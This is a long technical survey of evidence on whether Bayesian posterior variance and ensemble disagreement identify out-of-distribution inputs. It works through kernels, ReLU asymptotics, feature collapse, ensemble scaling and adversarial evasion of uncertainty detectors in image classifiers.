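To rule out approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes and allow exact inference. Take one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single input. With the weight variances scaled to the layer width and all scale factors set to 1, the kernel is

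$$k(x, x') = 1 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}\;\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(1, x)$ and $(1, x')$.

The density analogy for the RBF kernel fails here for two reasons. First, the prior variance isn't constant. It equals $1.5 + x^2/2$, which is 1.5 at $x = 0$ and 6 at $x = 3$. Second, covariance doesn't fall with distance. The input 3 has a covariance of 1.8 with 0, 6.0 with itself and 10.5 with 6, so a training point at 3 would contribute a "bump" that is higher at 6 than at 3.

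This can make a detector rank inputs in the wrong order. For example, with one training point at −3, another at 3, and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.85 at both training inputs but only 0.72 at 0, in the empty region between them. An RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 gives the right order, with a variance of 0.50 at the training inputs and 1.00 at 0.

The ReLU kernel can give higher variance at an unfamiliar input than at the training inputs. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives 0.01 at the training inputs and 0.61 at 0. D'Angelo and Henning argue only that the variance has no dependable relationship to density, not that it is always low in a gap. Their argument is therefore compatible with the experiment in which Foong and colleagues found high variance between two clusters for the same kind of network.

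Their own experiments used 20 training points from two clusters in a two-dimensional input space. With the RBF kernel, the posterior standard deviation followed the clusters closely. With a two-layer ReLU kernel it did not, although the model still predicted the training task well. They also tried 50 points from two concentric rings, where both the centre and the gap between the rings are unfamiliar, and the ReLU models did not have high uncertainty there. These findings are based on visual inspection of coloured maps, without AUC scores.

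### Finite networks and the weight prior

Real networks are finite, so Henning and colleagues repeated the comparison on finite networks using HMC, with five chains and 1,000 draws in total. At moderate widths, the maps of disagreement resembled those of the infinite networks. In a classification version with only five hidden ReLU units, the draws agreed in regions with no training data, whether disagreement was measured on logits or on probabilities. They acknowledge that limited computing restricted them to low-dimensional problems.

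The weight prior also matters. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors on the same network, one with its variance divided by the layer width and one with a variance that didn't depend on width. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

The network's output is a sum over hidden units, so with 100 units, its prior variance is about 100 times larger if the weight variance is not divided by width. At the training inputs, the labels keep the posterior variance low under either prior, so accuracy on familiar data is very weak evidence of which prior makes the better detector.

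### Pairs of digits

D'Angelo and Henning also compared the kernels on images, using their Gaussian processes trained to distinguish two digits at a time. The OOD inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The figures are averages over five pairs of digits:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUC, other digits | AUC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
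| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel has no theoretical link to density, yet it had the highest AUC on clothing and roughly matched the better RBF kernels on other digits, where results varied by about 0.06 between pairs. This complicates the argument, because a detector can evidently work well without a density justification.

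D'Angelo and Henning also show a clothing image with much lower uncertainty under the ReLU kernel than a test digit. However, they chose the two images as extremes, and such pairs are expected even when the AUC is high. With about 2,000 test digits and 10,000 clothing images, an AUC of 0.995 still means that the clothing image has the lower uncertainty in about 100,000 of the 20 million pairs.

More worryingly, they found that on planes through the space of all possible images, the points of lowest variance barely looked like digits. A benchmark made of real pictures would never include such images. They therefore suggest reversing the usual test by generating inputs with low variance and checking whether they resemble the training data. An RBF kernel passed this test on two-dimensional data, but neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel passed it on digits.

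### A better model that is a worse detector

Adding correct knowledge to the prior can remove the detection signal. D'Angelo and Henning sampled 35 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5, or about two periods. They compared an RBF kernel with a periodic kernel, under which every function in the prior repeats.

The periodic model did better than the RBF model on both test error and marginal likelihood, which are common measures for choosing between models. Its mean squared test error was 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF model, though both figures varied a lot between runs. Its log marginal likelihood was higher by about 4.1 on average, a factor of about 58 in marginal likelihood.

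The posterior variance $v(x)$ is useless for detecting OOD inputs on this problem. If the kernel has the correct period, then $v(x + 2\pi) = v(x)$ for every $x$, so an input of 100 gets exactly the same score as some input inside the training range. When OOD inputs are spread evenly over whole periods, the AUC is about 0.5.

D'Angelo and Henning connect this to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected error on new data. For a given fit to the training data, the bound is tighter when the posterior is closer to the prior. This favours a narrow prior concentrated on functions that fit the data, whereas high variance on unfamiliar inputs requires a prior with many functions that disagree on those inputs.

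The two aims can conflict, but a compromise is possible here. Multiplying the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel with a length scale of 20 makes the repetition fade slowly. With one training point and almost no noise, the variance is then 0.09 one period away and 0.92 five periods away. But predictions far from the data become uncertain even if the wave continues forever.

### More training data

With $n$ training points, half at $x = 1$ and half at $x = -1$, and the same prior and noise as before, the straight line through the origin has variance $v(x) = x^2/(n+1)$. At any fixed $x$, this variance shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

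| Training points | Variance at 1 | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 0.00050 | 0.0045 |

A variance threshold of 1 flags the input at 3 when there are two training points and misses it when there are 20. But the variance at 3 is always nine times the variance at 1, so the AUC for this pair of inputs doesn't change. Resetting the threshold on new calibration scores after each round of training solves the problem with the fixed threshold.

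In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of the position paper with the cat-dog example, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw the harsher conclusion that Bayesian methods get worse at OOD detection as in-distribution data accumulate, "exactly the opposite behavior we would desire". They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses to a single setting of the parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, every input would then count as familiar.

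They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a pre-trained network. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single trained network. However, they scored inputs by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so the result doesn't directly measure how well variance detects out-of-distribution inputs.

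Suppose the difference between two classes' logits has a posterior mean of 4 on both a familiar and an unfamiliar image. If its variance is 1 on the familiar image and 10 on the unfamiliar one, the predicted class's probability, averaged over the posterior, is about 0.97 and 0.86 respectively. If more data shrink both variances a hundredfold, the averaged probability is about 0.98 for both images, but the variance is still 10 times larger on the unfamiliar one. Ranking by variance therefore still separates the images when the averaged probability no longer does.

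The variance doesn't always vanish either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple counterexample with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data lie at 0, where the labels are random coin flips. At 1, the label equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Data at 0 give no information about the hidden bit, so the posterior variance of the label's probability stays at 0.25 at input 1 and at zero at input 0. A fixed threshold would therefore separate the two inputs however much data was collected at 0. A single label observed at input 1 would remove the uncertainty there.

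The counterexample depends on input 1 never appearing in training. If a small share $\eta$ of the training inputs comes from input 1 and the labels there are slightly noisy, the uncertainty eventually decays geometrically, though Young shows that it takes on the order of $1/\eta$ training points to fall much. The always-black corner pixels in MNIST resemble the case where input 1 never appears, because digits with black corners never constrain those pixels' weights. A last layer whose features vary in every direction during training is more like the straight line. More familiar data therefore shrink the variance on an unfamiliar input only if they constrain the function there.

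### The ratio of two densities

Even a variance that followed the training density perfectly would generally be a worse score than the ratio of OOD to in-distribution density. Paplhám and colleagues argued in July 2026 that this ratio is the ideal score, and Li and colleagues had used it a year earlier to criticise detectors based on density alone.

Their example has in-distribution inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density increases with $x$, so the best score is $x$ itself, with an AUC of $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Ranking by low training density is the same as ranking by $|x|$, which has an AUC of about 0.86 because it also gives high scores to inputs around −2, where OOD inputs are very rare. A posterior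 variance that followed the training density exactly would do no better.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how inputs are encoded, whereas density alone does. Li and colleagues point out that a change of encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor.

However, computing the ratio requires the OOD density, which users rarely know. A classifier trained on labelled in-distribution and OOD examples can estimate the ratio, but only for the OOD inputs it has seen. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The ratio is best treated as an upper limit on how well any detector can do against a particular set of OOD inputs.

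A detector is also limited by the information it receives. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance in feature space had an AUC of only 0.54. Exact Bayesian inference over the last layer would have the same problem, because the posterior variance depends only on the features, and a dog and a cat with the same features would get the same variance.

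Some researchers conclude that a model should estimate input density separately. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, call the missing part "domain uncertainty". They mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers, removed the images with the highest uncertainty first, and measured an ensemble's accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty was the worst of the scores they compared. Weighting the predicted probability by the input density helped substantially, but they used an oracle density that no real detector would have. They accept that density is often too difficult to model for images or text.

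Better density models may not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a network's ImageNet features, then simplified its covariance to make it fit the training distribution less well. Detection of unfamiliar objects improved steadily as the fit got worse.

### Good estimates of error, poor detection

If posterior variance estimates excess error and detection requires a density ratio, methods that estimate excess error well need not be good at detection, and vice versa. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with fourteen uncertainty methods. Measuring excess error requires the true label probabilities, so they used datasets in which several people labelled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

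They ranked the methods by how well each method's epistemic score identified images with high excess error, ranked them again by AUC, and compared the two rankings:

| Dataset | Rank correlation, near-OOD | Rank correlation, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| APPA-REAL (guesses of a person's age from a photograph) | 0.64 | 0.47 |

On DCIC, a collection of image datasets on specialised subjects such as plankton and tree species, the median correlation was 0.21. Random variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10H, because retraining with a different random seed gave a ranking by excess error that had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

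However, with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is roughly compatible with a true value anywhere between −0.4 and 0.65. The correlation also depends on the choice of loss. With two other measures of error, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were between 0.22 and 0.53. Excess error was measured only on familiar images, because only those had human labels. The results therefore show that ranking familiar images by excess error is a different skill from detecting unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that excess error is low on unfamiliar images.

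The overlap was also limited in their one-dimensional problem. At most about half of the top 20% of inputs by true excess error were also in the top 20% by density ratio.

### Kernels that depend on distance

One reply to D'Angelo and Henning is to choose an architecture whose prior does behave like an RBF kernel, and they show how. If the hidden units use a cosine instead of a ReLU, the kernel of an infinitely wide network with $d$ inputs contains the term

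$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2d}\right)$$

This is an RBF kernel with length scale $\sqrt{d}/\sigma_w$, where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the prior variance of the weights. The remaining term quickly becomes negligible as inputs move away from the origin. On the two-cluster data, both the infinite network and the HMC samples from a finite network had low variance only near the data, as desired.

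On images, the cosine network also has the same weaknesses as the RBF kernel. For MNIST, $d$ is 784, so setting $\sigma_w^2 = 10$ gives a length scale of about 8.9. The AUCs were 0.885 on other digits and 0.988 on clothing, almost the same as for the RBF kernel with a length scale of 10.

In an RBF network, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own centre, and the prior scatters the centres around the origin. This gave high uncertainty both at the centre of the two rings and between them. Very far from the origin, however, no unit responds, so the output is just the bias, which is the same for every input. If the training data determine the bias, all the draws give the same output there, so the most extreme inputs can get the lowest scores. Spreading the centres more widely moves this problem further from the origin.

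### Priors over functions

Another approach is to specify the desired functions directly, for example functions that vary as they would under an RBF kernel, and then search for a weight prior that produces them. Several methods do this, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that all of them need a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired behaviour.

They demonstrate the consequence with the ridgelet prior, a method that constructs a weight prior to match a chosen Gaussian process. In a network with 3,000 hidden units, functions drawn from the network looked like draws from the Gaussian process only inside the chosen interval. The user therefore has to choose a set that covers the OOD inputs before knowing what they will be. A wide interval may be enough in one dimension, but for images no finite sample comes close to covering the space.

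D'Angelo and Henning compare using a function-space prior with high variance on unfamiliar inputs to training on OOD data. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that such training can do harm. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to be uncertain on a separate collection of images. Detection improved on most of their OOD datasets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the training examples. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the same ten classes. A function-space prior with high variance over a broad set of inputs could do similar damage, since the model may be expected to handle some of those inputs.

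### Flagging predictions instead of inputs

The strongest defence of posterior variance is that users often want to know only whether to trust the prediction, not whether the input is unusual. In the periodic example, an input of 100 is far outside the training range, but if the wave continues that far, the prediction is good, the low variance is correct, and flagging the input would only create work.

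For this purpose excess error is the right target, at least when the posterior is ideal. Paplhám and colleagues also make the target more precise. Let $A(x)$ be the error that even the best possible predictor would make, and $E(x)$ the excess. If a user wants to accept as many inputs as possible while limiting both the total error and the excess error on accepted inputs, the best rule accepts $x$ when

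$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, only the excess error counts, which is the case for using variance alone. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the rule limits total error, and the user should include noise in the score.

They give an example with two images. In one, the true probabilities are split evenly between cat and dog, and the classifier predicts exactly that. Its log loss is 0.69, all of it unavoidable. The other image is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its loss is 0.60, all of it excess. Someone trying to reduce total error should reject the ambiguous image first, while someone looking for mistakes that a better model could avoid should reject the cat image first.

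In practice, methods that reduce total error well often reduce excess error well too. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of methods by these two measures had a correlation of 0.96, far higher than either ranking's correlation with OOD detection performance. A high detection AUC is therefore weak evidence of trustworthy predictions, so a developer who needs them should test for them directly.

This defence works best when unfamiliar inputs still have correct answers, as with noisy scans or photographs from a different hospital. Li and colleagues think that many users in such cases would prefer a model that handles the change to one that only detects it. The defence is much weaker for new classes, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier, because there is no true function there, so the variance of the draws cannot reflect uncertainty about one.

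## When trained networks agree on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

Practical detectors use trained networks instead of exact posteriors, and these networks can agree on unfamiliar inputs even without distortions from the sampler. The scores of ReLU classifiers level off far from the data. Hidden layers can map an unfamiliar input to familiar features. Larger networks tend to disagree less, and an attacker can search for inputs on which all the draws make the same mistake.

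### ReLU classifiers far from the data

Suppose a hospital's classifier uses twelve measurements of each patient, and a faulty device reports one of them as 5,000 instead of 50. This ought to be an easy OOD input to catch. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a ReLU classifier's probabilities stops responding as such a value grows. The argument has four steps:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the logits are a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
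2. Increase one measurement and hold the others fixed. The input moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since the number of regions is finite, the input eventually stays in one of them.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate, given by an entry of $V$. If no entry is zero, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity.
4. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. If the rates differ between classes, the class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead, and its probability approaches 1.

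The same happens in every posterior draw, although the draws have different regions and may favour different classes. Once the probabilities from all the draws settle, any score computed from them settles too. The theorem covers class variance, mutual information, predictive entropy and the highest class probability.

The score becomes constant, but it may be a high constant. Suppose there are two classes, and far from the data the difference between their logits changes with the measurement at a rate that varies between draws, with a standard deviation of 1. Draws with a positive rate end at a probability of 1 and the others at 0. If a share $q$ of the draws ends at 1, the variance approaches $q(1-q)$:

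| Average rate | Share of draws ending at 1 | Variance far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.022 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 0.00003 |

The detector catches the faulty reading in the top row but misses it in the bottom row, and would still miss it at 5 million.

The proof changes one feature at a time and requires that $V$ has no zero entries in the last region of any draw. A decision boundary parallel to the direction of change breaks this condition, but it seems to hold fairly often. In a test on two interlocking crescents of points, only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero in their $V$. An ensemble trained to encourage diversity also had fewer of the large areas of constant certainty. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to discrete features or to the GELU units common in language models. The result also matters less for images,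 because a pixel's brightness has a maximum.

The theorem also doesn't cover the variance of the logits. In every row of the example's table, the variance of the logit difference grows with the square of the measurement, so a detector that used it would flag the faulty reading in all four cases if the reading were large enough. For numerical data with unbounded features, this seems a good reason to prefer logits, despite their other drawbacks.

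### How much a partly Bayesian network helps

An ordinary ReLU network has a worse problem, which Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019: scaling up almost any input drives the network's confidence to 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the weights limits this overconfidence. For two classes and Gaussian weights, the averaged probability is approximately

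$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ are the mean and variance of the logit. Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance and $v$ to its square. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, and their ratio settles at a finite value.

The limit holds even if only the last layer is Bayesian. In that case, confidence far away is at most

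$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest variance in any direction.

This result is compatible with Ulmer and Cinà's, because the score settles at a constant in both. It also helps a variance-based detector, because a ceiling on confidence sets a minimum variance. Once every draw has settled at 0 or 1, the variance is $q(1-q)$, so a confidence ceiling of 0.9 means a variance of at least 0.09. But if the training data constrain the weights tightly in some direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 1, so the minimum variance is close to zero.

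Kristiadi and colleagues also tested classifiers with more than two classes, which their proof doesn't cover. The OOD inputs were images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000. The score was low confidence in the averaged prediction, not variance:

| Training data | AUC, ordinary network | AUC, last-layer Laplace | AUC, Laplace on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
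| CIFAR-10 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| SVHN | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The ordinary networks were more confident about the noise than about nearly all the familiar images. A Bayesian last layer fixed this in three cases but not for MNIST, where average confidence on the noise was still 99.9%. The gain was small for natural OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the last-layer method raised the AUC from 0.958 to 0.964. The noise test also somewhat favoured the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by making the networks less certain on unscaled noise.

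Later that year, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledged that the ceiling can be too high to be useful. They add a Gaussian process to the trained network's output. The added variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, faster than the square of the mean, so confidence falls all the way to an even split between the classes. In the two-class example, half the draws would then end on each side, with a variance of 0.25. The Gaussian process leaves the mean output unchanged and adds almost no variance near the origin, where they place the data, so by itself it can't help with an unfamiliar input close to the training data. To improve the uncertainty there, they also apply it to the network's hidden features.

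A user can check for this problem by multiplying one feature of some familiar inputs by 10, 100 and 1,000 and plotting the variance. If the curve flattens below the threshold, the detector will miss extreme values of that feature. A range check on each feature would catch them.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A classifier's last layer receives only the features that the earlier layers compute from the input. Training rewards features that separate the known classes, and the network can discard everything else. An unfamiliar input may therefore have nearly the same features as a training input, a problem called feature collapse. This happened when Li and colleagues showed dogs to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A Bayesian last layer can't undo the collapse. An ensemble has some protection because each member learns its own features, so one network may classify a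 shoe as a 2 while another classifies it as an 8.

Spectral normalization is meant to prevent collapse. It limits how far a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, by scaling down the layer's weight matrix $W$ whenever its largest singular value exceeds a bound. On its own, a limit on stretching doesn't stop distances from shrinking, but it can do so in a residual network, where each block adds a correction $g(h)$ to its input $h$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $L$, and $L$ is below 1, then

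$$\big\lVert (h + g(h)) - (h' + g(h')) \big\rVert \;\ge\; (1 - L)\,\lVert h - h' \rVert$$

The correction is too small to cancel the original difference, so different inputs keep different features.

Wizgall and colleagues tested this on the 13 datasets with simulated labels, including the wine data. Their residual blocks apply a ReLU after the addition, which can still merge points, so the inequality gives no strict guarantee for them. So they compared the distances between nearby inputs with the distances between those inputs' features. Spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between these distances by 0.21 on average, while strong weight decay, a conventional way to constrain a network, raised it by only 0.01.

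They then checked whether each method's epistemic uncertainty ranked inputs more accurately. These are the changes in rank correlation with the true values:

| Method | Normalized, against expected excess error | Normalized, against ideal variance | Weight decay, against expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.103 | +0.077 | +0.049 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.154 | +0.023 |
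| Deep ensemble | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.020 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | −0.135 | −0.016 |

Methods that use the features of a single network improved, ensembles and dropout hardly changed, and SWAG got worse. The Laplace methods tended to improve more on tasks where distances were better preserved. The evidential network showed no such pattern, so something else probably explains its improvement. Deeper networks preserved distances less well, even though none had more than four residual blocks, so much deeper networks may need the technique more.

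For last-layer Laplace, normalization raised the AUC for detecting red wines from 0.933 to 0.982 on all wines, and from 0.424 to 0.580 on wines matched for distance. Plain Mahalanobis distance also had an AUC of 0.982 on all wines. Even after normalization, the typical variance on the matched red wines was only 1.04 times that on the matched whites. Normalization thus mostly restores sensitivity to distance, which is enough to detect red wines among all wines but not among those matched for distance. It may help less for images, because distance in pixel space is a poor guide to whether a picture is familiar.

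Feature collapse is fairly easy to spot by measuring how far each unfamiliar input is from its nearest training input, first using the raw inputs and then using their features. If the unfamiliar inputs are unusually far from the training data by the first measure but not by the second, the network has discarded the difference.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, often found that posterior draws from larger networks disagreed less, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. They trained fully connected networks of many widths on different amounts of data and measured disagreement as mutual information, using ensembles of ten networks and dropout with 30 draws. When they trained on a fixed number of MNIST digits, wider networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement dropped sharply for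 large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak.

With house numbers as OOD inputs, the AUC fell below 0.5 in that case and also for small networks trained on many images. Large networks with plenty of data still detected house numbers well, so large size alone did not make the detector fail.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that wide networks agree because of averaging. If a group's prediction is the average of $M$ independent networks, each with variance $v$, the variance between groups is $v/M$, so large groups differ little. Kirsch suggests that a wide network is implicitly such a group because it averages over many internal units, so several wide networks would agree for the same reason.

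To show the effect with explicit groups, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into anywhere from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less, and the AUC against house numbers fell slightly. Kirsch attributes the fall to the lost disagreement, but the number of groups is a confounding factor. Estimating disagreement from two groups instead of 24 adds a lot of noise, which alone can lower the AUC. By contrast, dividing every variance by 12 wouldn't change the ranking of inputs, and mutual information behaves almost the same way when disagreements are small.

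Kirsch's test on digits also shows that more disagreement between networks does not always mean better detection. As the networks grew wider, mutual information fell on both digits and clothing, but the AUC rose slightly. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. This recovered much of the lost mutual information, but the extracted ensemble, scored by entropy, detected clothing less well than the original network. Kirsch considers the results consistent with hidden averaging but not proof of it.

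Kirsch also mentions the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which different random starts can lead to the same function. This depends on how the networks start. Young analysed ensembles that fit their training data exactly and found that the variance at an input $x$ can equal

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $Px$ is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data. An image with 100 bright corner pixels of value 1, in a model trained on digits with black corners, would have a variance of 1 from these pixels if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.01 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on a training setting. The ranking of inputs doesn't, as long as nothing else contributes to the variance.

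Young also describes a case where disagreement disappears. Some models train on many related tasks and learn to give the correct Bayesian prediction directly. If the label depends on a hidden coin flip, every such model learns to predict 0.5. An ensemble of them has zero variance, so a variance-based detector would miss the uncertainty about the flip, even though the entropy of their prediction would be at its maximum.

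Networks can also agree for reasons other than large size. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembled networks for graph data made very similar predictions despite different random starts, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. Combining them improved the log loss on those inputs by less than 3%.

### Disagreement between language models

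The evidence from language models is more encouraging. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement as the gap between the models' average loss and the loss of their combined prediction. Across several families of models, this gap was roughly proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by only about 17% to 37%.

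Errors shared by all members shrank faster than the disagreement between them. In one family trained on web text, the exponent was 0.240 for shared error and 0.162 for disagreement, so the ratio of disagreement to shared error rose by about 20% with every tenfold increase in size. Larger ensembles like these would disagree less, but their disagreement would miss a smaller share of their error. The calculated size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach.

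One set of models also disagreed more about music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than about ordinary web text. Disagreement on these specialised texts fell slowly as the models got larger. A detector relies on this kind of gap, but a higher average doesn't guarantee a high AUC, because the scores of individual passages from the two groups can still overlap.

These results come mainly from models trained separately from the start, which is expensive. A cheaper approach trains one model part of the way and then makes copies that see the remaining data in different orders. If the copies share a fraction $s$ of the training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of disagreement lost is roughly

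$$0.857\,s^{0.445}$$

Networks that share half their training lose about 63% of their disagreement. Separately trained low-rank adapters that started from a model 62.5% of the way through training disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full copies from the same point. By the formula, those copies keep about 30% of the original disagreement, so the adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%. This supports the earlier worry that sampled adapters would agree too much because they share a pre-trained model.

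Adding a training penalty for agreement did increase disagreement, but mostly by making the individual models worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found little overall benefit.

When trained networks disagree less, the variance is low on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A threshold set earlier then flags almost nothing, but the AUC may be as good as before. A user who moves to a larger model should therefore recompute both the threshold and the AUC, since only a fall in the AUC shows that the detector has become worse at ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

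### Inputs altered to mislead the model

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Unlike random noise, these changes have effects that add up. Suppose a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with typical weights of 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the logit by about 0.14. If every change pushes the logit in the same direction, the shift is about 3.9.

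Posterior draws may not reveal an attack by reacting differently to it, because draws that fit the same data have much in common. Suppose each weight has a part of size 0.04 that is the same in every draw, plus a part that varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. Changing each input value by 0.1 in the direction of the shared part's sign shifts the logit by 3.1 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 between draws. Draws that all started near −1.5 would end near 1.6, so they would switch class together and the variance would stay low.

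In promising early tests, Reuben Feinman and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). Their detector combined variance across dropout draws with an estimate of density in the network's feature space. In 2018, Smith and Gal explained why mutual information seemed to work for detecting adversarial inputs, but they also found regions where dropout networks made confident predictions without good reason. They suggested using ensembles of dropout networks to reduce the problem.

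Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated Feinman's detector, along with nine others, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The original tests used attacks aimed only at the classifier. Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker also knew about the detector, and they searched for inputs that would fool both. Dropout was the most resistant of the defences they tried, but it didn't stop the attack. On CIFAR-10, it made the necessary changes to the input nearly five times larger.

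Dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior, but networks sampled with HMC are also vulnerable to manipulated inputs. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues attacked HMC-sampled networks and networks that used faster approximations, and found all of them highly vulnerable, even to fairly simple attacks. The attacks worked against both the predictions and detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed Bayesian networks were naturally robust. HMC on a neural network isn't exact either, but these results make it unlikely that better sampling alone would solve the problem.

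The idea has nevertheless lasted. Fellaji and Pennerath still listed the detection of adversarial attacks among the applications of epistemic uncertainty in 2024.

An attacker may also want to raise the variance on ordinary inputs, which could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. In 2023, Emanuele Ledda and colleagues studied attacks on the uncertainty estimate, including cases where the attacker doesn't care whether the prediction is right.

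A high AUC on natural OOD data doesn't show how well the detector handles manipulated inputs, because AUC is an average over inputs that nobody chose to fool it. Suppose one natural OOD image in a million gets both a confident wrong label and a very low variance. Together, such images can lower the AUC by at most one millionth, but an attacker needs to find only one. A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate doesn't help, since the guarantee covers only ordinary in-distribution inputs.

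A successful attack may also leave no visible sign in the scores, because it is designed to make the variance look normal. The weakness appears only in a test where the attacker knows the networks, the score and the threshold. Such a test should measure how often an altered input both changes the prediction and evades the detector, for each size of change allowed. If the detector uses fresh random draws for every input, the attacker must be able to account for this randomness, or the test will make the detector look safer than it is.
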